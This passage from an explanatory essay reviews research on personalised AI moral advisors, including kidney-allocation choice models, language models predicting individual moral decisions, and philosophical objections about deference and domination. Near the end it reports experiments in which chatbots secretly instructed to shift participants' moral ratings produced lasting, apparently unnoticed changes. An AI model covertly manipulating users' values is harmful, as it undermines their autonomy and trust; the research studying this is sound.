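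### Models closer to how people decide

That last objection applies even to a model that predicts accurately, if it reaches its predictions in a way the person would not recognise. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built a model to address this objection. The model first adjusts each feature using a rule learned from the person's choices. The rule might ignore the feature, apply a threshold, or give each additional unit less weight. The model then adds up the adjusted values to score each patient, and converts the difference between the two patients' scores into a probability with the same formula as in the surgeon example.

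If *h* is the editing rule for dependents and *n* is the number of dependents, an additive model requires *h*(*n*) to be a fixed weight times *n*. The new model drops that requirement, so for the interviewee who cared only whether a patient had dependents, *h*(0) could be 0 while *h*(1) and *h*(2) were both 0.30. The rule for one feature can also depend on the value of another, so the model can represent people who count dependents only when the patient is young.

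The researchers tested the model on 55 people from Boerstler and colleagues' studies. It predicted 90% of choices in both studies, compared with 90% and 89% for logistic regression, the standard additive method. So more realistic rules hardly improved the predictions. Most of the pairs had randomly chosen features, and many would not have been close decisions, so the 90% is weak evidence of how well the model would predict choices in the hard cases where a surgeon would most want advice.

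The new model gives a more detailed account of a person's choices. In one participant's model, having any dependents mattered far more than how many, and extra decades of life counted only for patients without dependents. Neither pattern appeared in the logistic regression. The researchers also simulated people whose rules they knew, and the model recovered the thresholds in those rules. A real person has no known rule to check the model against, and when two models predict equally well, the choices alone give little reason to believe one account over the other. The person might recognise one of the accounts, which is a reason to let users inspect the model.

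Cousins and colleagues' fitted models give each patient a score, so they still cannot reproduce some ways of deciding. One interviewee put years of life first and looked at dependents only if the years were close. Suppose "close" means less than five years apart, and take three invented patients. A would gain 10 years and has two dependents, B would gain 14 and has one, and C would gain 18 and has none. This rule ranks A above B and B above C on dependents, but C above A on years. No set of scores can reproduce that circle. The models' inability to reproduce it may be an advantage in an advisor, since many people who noticed the circle would want to resolve it.

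A person may also have no preference. Boerstler and colleagues point out that someone who is indifferent between two patients can pick a different one each time and still be following a consistent policy. In *Indecision Modeling* (2021), Duncan McElfresh, Schaich Borg, Sinnott-Armstrong, Conitzer and others studied this by letting people flip a coin instead of choosing. Dickerson and colleagues say their models of indecision cover several reasons for it: the patients may be too similar, both may deserve the kidney, or neither may.

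An advisor that could report a toss-up would be more honest than one that always names a patient, but it would also be harder to build. Dickerson and colleagues took 132 people from McElfresh's data, each with 40 judgments, and fitted two kinds of small model to 20 of each person's answers. The models predicted 77% and 82% of the remaining choices between two patients, but only 71% and 76% when a coin flip was a third option.

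Twenty answers were enough for a useful model with only three features (age, drinking and dependents). A realistic case has more features, so a user would have to give more answers.

### Using a language model instead

Language models may not remove the need to model each person individually, even though they are trained on a great deal of human moral writing. Dickerson and colleagues had nine language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, choose which patient should receive a kidney. The models' choices largely matched most people's in clear cases but often differed from the majority's in the controversial cases from Boerstler and colleagues. Some models always chose the younger patient, or always the lighter drinker, whereas people were willing to trade one feature against another.

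The language models also rarely chose to flip a coin, and they gave much the same answer each time. Across one set of pairs, 17% of human answers went against the majority, while the figure for the language models was between 0.2% and 6%. The human answers came from many different people, whereas the researchers asked the same program repeatedly. One person's answers would also vary less than a crowd's, so the difference counts less against the models than it seems to.

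The more relevant test for a moral GPS used the same 132 people. The researchers showed each language model 20 of a person's decisions and asked it to decide the other 20 as that person would. The language models were right 51% to 64% of the time, and the examples brought little or no consistent improvement. The small models fitted to the same 20 decisions were right 77% and 82% of the time. The language models' general knowledge of what people say about kidneys did not help much in predicting how one person weighs age against drinking.

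Further training on 3,960 decisions pooled from all the participants raised the accuracy of one open model, Qwen-3-14B, from 58% to 77%, about the same as that of small models trained on the pooled data. But the retrained language models were bad at recognising indecision. Most of the coin flips they predicted were in cases that the person had decided, and they missed more than three quarters of the cases in which the person had flipped a coin.

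The results favour the team's hybrid method for the models tested, but much stronger language models have appeared since, and they may be better at learning from 20 examples.

### An error or a change of mind

The team wants the advisor to correct a surgeon's choices as well as predict them, so the advisor must distinguish an error from a considered change of mind. If she gives a different answer because she is tired, the model should ignore it, but if she has thought harder about the case, the new answer should replace her earlier ones.

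The participants in *Moral Change or Noise?* who gave the most stable answers relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these participants may have become tired and taken a short cut, or may have worked out what they cared about. An advisor should learn from their early answers in the first case and from their later ones in the second. The record of choices is the same either way, which the researchers regard as a basic limitation of learning from choices alone.

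Six pairs appeared twice in each session, so researchers can distinguish people who contradict themselves within half an hour from people who are consistent on each day but change their answers between days. The first pattern looks more like noise and the second more like a change of view. If the variation is noise, a model that averages over many answers may represent a person better than any single answer does, as the team hopes. But a lasting change can still have a bad cause, such as boredom with the task, and someone can waver within one session because the case is hard.

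Asking people for their reasons would supply some of what is missing. In the moral GPS, users would decide which of their past answers to disown. This should work well for plain mistakes, such as overlooking a feature or favouring a friend, but it works less well for someone who has no settled view. The questions can also change the answer, as when two interviewees changed their minds about dependents after the interviewer asked them to explain.

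Another interviewee first said that the hours a patient could work after the transplant should not matter, but then considered them when comparing two patients, as a sign of quality of life. Considering them is a bias by Sinnott-Armstrong's definition, so an advisor that relied on the original list of features would correct for it. The interviewer heard the reason for the change, but a survey would have recorded only which patient the person chose.

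## Whether people should take moral advice from a model of themselves

Even if a model predicts a surgeon's judgments well and leaves out the influences she rejects, she still needs a reason to listen to it. Philosophers have raised several doubts about taking moral advice from AI, but most concern other designs or artificial moral advisors in general. Some of these doubts are weaker when the user trains and corrects the advisor, while others are stronger.

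### Learning from verdicts that may be wrong

An AI can learn to find lung cancers that radiologists miss, because some of the scans it learns from show early cancers that radiologists overlooked and later tests revealed. Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022), in *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*, point out that an AI that learns only from the verdicts of ethics committees has no such later tests to learn from. At best it will match the committees, because nothing in its data shows where they went wrong.

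Demaree-Cotton and colleagues were criticising a system for clinical ethics designed by Meier and colleagues, but their argument also applies to an AI that learns from one surgeon's answers. The Duke team's advisor can still be useful despite this argument because the team has a more modest aim. At 3 a.m. the surgeon judges less well than she does on a good day, so a copy of her good-day judgment would help her. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues accept that an AI that merely matched a committee would likewise be useful when there was no time to convene one. The Duke method also removes the effect of features that the surgeon thinks should not count. That can bring her closer to her own standards, but it cannot show her that the standards are mistaken.

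They also worry that the trade-offs people accept in easy cases may not be right in hard ones. Committees agree most readily on easy cases, such as whether to operate on an unconscious adult when the surgery will be painful but will probably save the patient's life. It is much less clear whether a child should go through three months of painful intensive care for a tiny chance of an acceptable quality of life. This is less of a problem for the Duke surveys, which deliberately include conflicts that divide people, though they describe each patient by only a few features.

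Demaree-Cotton and colleagues are themselves fairly hopeful about a method like the Duke team's. They suggest training an AI on very many judgments by ordinary people about simple cases. The AI could then combine all the considerations in a complicated case, whereas a person's intuitions shift with whichever aspect they attend to. This works only if what the AI learns from simple cases still holds in complicated ones, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's own example of the parent convicted of child abuse gives reason to doubt that it always does.

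An AI advisor might also be useful when it is wrong. If it shows how much weight it gave to a patient's autonomy, a committee that disagrees can say which weight its members would change and why. People often don't know where their strong moral intuitions come from, so the disagreement could help doctors explain their decision to the patient.

### People with bad values

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg answer the worry about accuracy by claiming only that their AI would provide evidence of what an ideal observer would judge. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, defends personalised AI advisors but claims less for them. Lang's advisor tells users what they would tell themselves if they were more like the people they wish to be. Such advice is evidence about right and wrong only if there is an independent reason to trust those wishes.

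Lang's more modest claim exposes a gap in the Duke proposal. A well-informed person who isn't confused can still be cruel. Even the impartiality that Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg require would not rule out every bad judgment. A surgeon could judge all heavy drinkers equally harshly, and her corrected model would do so even more reliably than she does.

Lang considers a eugenicist who sincerely believes in coercive sterilisation and asks whether a personalised advisor would strengthen his resolve. One possible reply is to accept this as a drawback, as people do with other technologies that can serve good and bad ends. Another is to block values far outside current moral opinion, much as commercial chatbots refuse some requests. Lang prefers a third reply, that an advisor that questions its users will subject bad values to more scrutiny than they would otherwise get. This is a guess about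 psychology, and the questioning might just as easily help a eugenicist develop better arguments for his view.

In kidney allocation, the more practical protection is that the surgeon does not make the rules alone. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg also think that comparing models of different people could explain why those people disagree, and could help us understand old friends whose moral judgments have always puzzled us.

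### People whose values change

Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, object that existing designs, including one that two of them, Giubilini and Savulescu, proposed earlier, treat a person's morality as static. They argue that people form their values partly by making choices. An environmentalist whose family lives far away may not know which matters more to her until she decides whether to fly home. People also remember their past choices in self-serving ways, so asking them what they value is not enough.

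Their alternative is a hypothetical system called iSAGE, a language model further trained on one person's data. The user would choose the data, which could include reflections on ethical topics, social media posts, conversations about dilemmas and records of behaviour. In their example, Alex cares about her family but has a new job with long hours. iSAGE detects from her calendar and email that she is visiting home less often. It suggests video calls, and also reports that over the past year she has come to give her career more weight relative to her family. Alex can then decide whether she wants to become a person with those priorities.

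The objection applies only partly to the moral GPS, since users can retrain it whenever they like. But they first have to notice that they have changed, whereas iSAGE is meant to detect the change for them. But iSAGE also learns from what people do, including what they do badly. Alex's calendar looks the same whether she has come to care less about her parents or is neglecting them against her better judgment. The Duke team partly avoids this problem by asking for judgments that people make when they are calm.

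Giubilini and colleagues call their contribution purely theoretical. They cite evidence that language models can infer preferences from personal data, but nobody had tested this for moral guidance. The language models that Dickerson and colleagues tried on kidney choices did poorly, though they had none of the person's own writing to learn from. Giubilini and colleagues also admit that the advice could do harm. For example, an environmentalist who learns how far she falls short might give up on the cause.

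Any personalised advisor needs a way to respond when a user rejects what it says about her. Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem. An advisor that "drops anchor" keeps to the values the user started with, and one that "chases the horizon" accepts whatever she says now. Suppose an advisor reminds a lapsed vegetarian of her ideals when a host offers her meat, and she replies that she doesn't hold them. The model may have been wrong about her, she may have changed her mind, or she may still hold the ideal and be making an excuse because she finds it hard to live by.

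Lang's solution is for the advisor and the user to reason together. The advisor would ask what had changed and expect a fuller explanation for a sudden, large change than for a small one. If the answers didn't settle the matter, it would leave its model of the user unchanged for now. It would treat guilt as a sign that the user was making an excuse, and a feeling of distance from the old ideal as a sign of real change. Lang accepts that these signs can mislead. Huckleberry Finn feels guilty about helping Jim escape from slavery, and an advisor that took his guilt at face value would side with the slave hunters.

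The surgeon in the invented example is in the vegetarian's position if she decides to keep the points she gives for knowing a patient. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's method has no test for whether she has discovered a value or excused a bias. Lang's questions would help, but she would have to answer them while training the model or after the operation, because there is no time during the call.

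### Predicting a decision that someone has to make

In a series of papers in 2025, philosophers argued over whether moral advice should be personal. In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, Matthieu Queloz says that truths about geography fit together into one consistent system, so if one person should believe that Paris is west of Prague, everyone should. He thinks that truths about values do not form such a system. The less systematic they are, he argues, the more a decision about what to do depends on the person making it, and the less an AI can do the deliberating.

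Muriel Leuenberger argued in *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors* (2025) that the personal nature of such decisions favours generalist advisors, although it might seem to favour an advisor built around one person. A generalist advisor can set out considerations and leave the user to work out what they mean for her, while a model of her own values appears to have done that work already. Queloz replied in *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors* (2025) that both kinds are limited for the same underlying reason.

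Lang quotes Queloz's complaint that a personalised language model "seeks to predict what the agent must decide". The complaint also applies to the Duke proposal, because its model makes such predictions. Lang answers that the complaint succeeds only against advisors that dictate to their users. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg can give the same answer, since their surgeon forms her own view before comparing it with the prediction.

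Their answer is convincing when the surgeon has made a slip, but less so when the options are evenly matched. Lang draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who thinks that in some hard choices neither option is better and the person has to commit to one. If the surgeon faces such a choice, a prediction that she is 62% likely to pick patient B does not give her a reason to pick B. The model is also least reliable in such close cases.

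### Deferring to the machine

In *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai distinguish two ways of learning from someone. If a friend tells you it is raining, you may take his word for it, but if he points at the window, you can see for yourself. They call a moral advisor an authority machine if people take its word, and an inspiration machine if it helps them see for themselves. They want only inspiration machines, because someone who knows that an act is wrong but doesn't understand why will struggle with a slightly different case.

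Landes and colleagues object in particular to advisors that work from the user's own values. People tend to think their own moral values are better than other people's, so they will readily trust a machine given those values. They may also feel that they finished the moral work when they set it up. The objection was aimed at Giubilini and Savulescu's design, but it applies more strongly to a moral GPS. A user who has spent hours correcting a model may understand it well, or she may feel that she has earned the right to stop thinking.

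The Duke team's best reply is that its model is understandable. The surgeon can see that the model ranks patient B higher because of years of life gained and time on the waiting list, and she can dispute either reason. Landes and colleagues accept that even a recommendation given without reasons can be a source of inspiration if the user treats it as something to think about. Whether the surgeon does so will depend on the situation, and she is likely to defer to the model if she is tired and has only a few minutes to decide.

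Some of the general arguments against moral deference are weaker when people defer to a model of themselves. Landes and colleagues cite Fileva's view that people who defer on moral questions free-ride on others' moral work. A surgeon who follows her own model relies on work she did earlier. This is somewhat like keeping a resolution, except that a resolution covers cases its maker had in mind, while the model extends her answers to patients she never considered.

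In *AI Moral Enhancement*, Volkman and Gabriels (2023) object that such proposals leave out how people already improve morally, by talking to each other. An ethics committee allows for this better than a surgeon using the advisor alone at home. If the committee uses the advisor's predictions to choose which cases to discuss, its members still talk those cases through.

### Power over the user

A detailed record of someone's moral views is sensitive. The surgeon's model, for example, would show how much she counts drinking against patients, and a rejected patient's lawyer might want to see it. The user is also rarely the only person who shapes the system that holds the record. O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022) raise both problems in *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, where they discuss Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's proposal among other designs.

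Queloz discussed the power an advisor could have over its user in *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025), a commentary on Lang. If they disagree about what she really values, the advisor can cite 132 earlier occasions on which she felt differently, and she may find that hard to resist even if she is right. Lang replied in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* (2025) that strong evidence should be hard to resist. If 30 friends and relatives all remembered her feeling differently, or her own diaries showed it, she ought to take that seriously too.

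Lang is right about what the user used to think, but the 132 occasions are much weaker evidence of what she should think now, especially if she has just learned something new. Lang also argues that outsiders have little room to manipulate an advisor that takes in information only from its user, but concedes that making companies or governments build it that way, and checking that they have, is a separate problem.

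Queloz also wants the public to be able to contest the norms that such systems apply, and thinks that some civic burdens should not be personalised. In kidney allocation, for example, patients have an interest in knowing and challenging the rules, which is harder if the outcome depends on the private weights of whichever surgeon is on call. This counts against using a personal advisor to choose between patients, but not against using one to help a committee member think about the policy.

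### Whether the GPS analogy helps

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg mention a fear, raised by Cave and colleagues in 2019, that people who depend on a moral AI will lose their own skill at moral judgment and find it hard to detect the AI's mistakes. They reply that these dangers are "overblown", that designers can minimise them, and that the benefit of fewer moral mistakes outweighs any remaining danger. They give no evidence for this reply, which comes just after they compare their AI to a driver's GPS.

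The comparison with GPS weakens the case for AI moral advisors on this point. Landes and colleagues cite research that constant use of GPS leads people to lose their ability to find their way, and they note that drivers who follow navigation apps learn a new area more slowly. Most drivers accept the loss because they only want to arrive. Following the philosopher Shannon Vallor, Landes and colleagues argue that moral skill is different because it is valuable in itself and no gain in another skill makes up for losing it. Leuenberger has a similar worry about ordinary recommendations, and warns in *AI 'can stunt the skills necessary for independent self-creation'* that people who always let an AI find the music, career or political candidate they like may forget how to do it themselves.

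The Duke team could offer a better defence than the one in its paper. A driver does nothing to build the map, but users of a moral GPS practise moral judgment when they judge dozens or hundreds of conflicts and then examine the result. Surgeons who consult an advisor only on difficult nights would also still make plenty of decisions alone. The risk is greater if the tool spreads to hiring, promotion and personal life, as the team hopes, and people consult it every day.

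Landes and colleagues also mention that professional Go players played better after studying the moves of Go programs. But a Go player can find out whether a strange move works by seeing who wins, while the surgeon has no equivalent test for strange moral advice, so she can't learn from her advisor in quite the same way.

### Experiments on AI moral advice

Experiments can show how readily people change their moral judgments after talking to an AI. The experiments described here used general advice or general chatbots, not a model the participant had trained.

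In a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff compared moral advice from AI and from humans. In nine dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, advice to follow moral rules made people more likely to follow them, while advice to maximise the good had little effect. In twenty everyday dilemmas, both altruistic and selfish advice changed people's decisions. AI advice was about as persuasive as human advice in both studies.

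Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, used instructions to create two versions of GPT-4o, one that argued from moral rules and one that argued from consequences. The 124 participants first judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots and judged it again, and two weeks after that they judged all 20 alone again. The researchers used the answers to estimate separately how strongly each person leaned towards rules and towards consequences.

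The two groups started out alike. After the conversations, people who had talked to the rule-based chatbot leaned 0.90 standard deviations more towards rules than the others did, and those who had talked to the other chatbot leaned 0.98 standard deviations more towards consequences. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.90 puts the average member of one group above about 82% of the other. Two weeks later the gaps had narrowed to 0.53 and 0.73. These are large effects for a single session, though participants saw the same dilemmas each time and may have remembered the arguments about them. In a second experiment, the shifts also affected how people evaluated social and political policies.

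Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, studied 53 young adults in Hong Kong. Participants rated on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and four with a neutral one. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings of the acts discussed with the neutral chatbot hardly changed.

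The chatbot always pushed participants towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way when people rate the same thing again. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out this drift as the explanation. They also infer that participants were unaware of the influence, because participants rated the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. This evidence is indirect, since people can like someone they know is trying to persuade them. Participants' views on how much to punish the wrongdoers changed less consistently.

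Both chatbot experiments used programs that argued for a position chosen by the researchers. A moral GPS would present users with a version of their own views, which might influence them less because it would be closer to what they already think. But it might influence them more if Landes and colleagues are right that people trust a machine based on their own values.

Persuasion would create a special problem for an advisor that keeps learning from its user. Lang warns that users may believe a false claim about their own values because a machine made it, and that their values may then change to match. Suppose the surgeon's model gives dependents too much weight because it learned from too few answers. If she accepts its advice, her next answers will also give dependents more weight, and the model will appear to have been accurate from the start. The team could ask her to record her own judgment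 before she sees the prediction, and train the model only on those judgments. But if the influence lasts for weeks, as it did in both experiments, even her unaided answers will partly reflect it. Researchers could measure this by secretly altering one weight in some volunteers' models, then checking how many notice and whether the others' later judgments move towards the altered weight.
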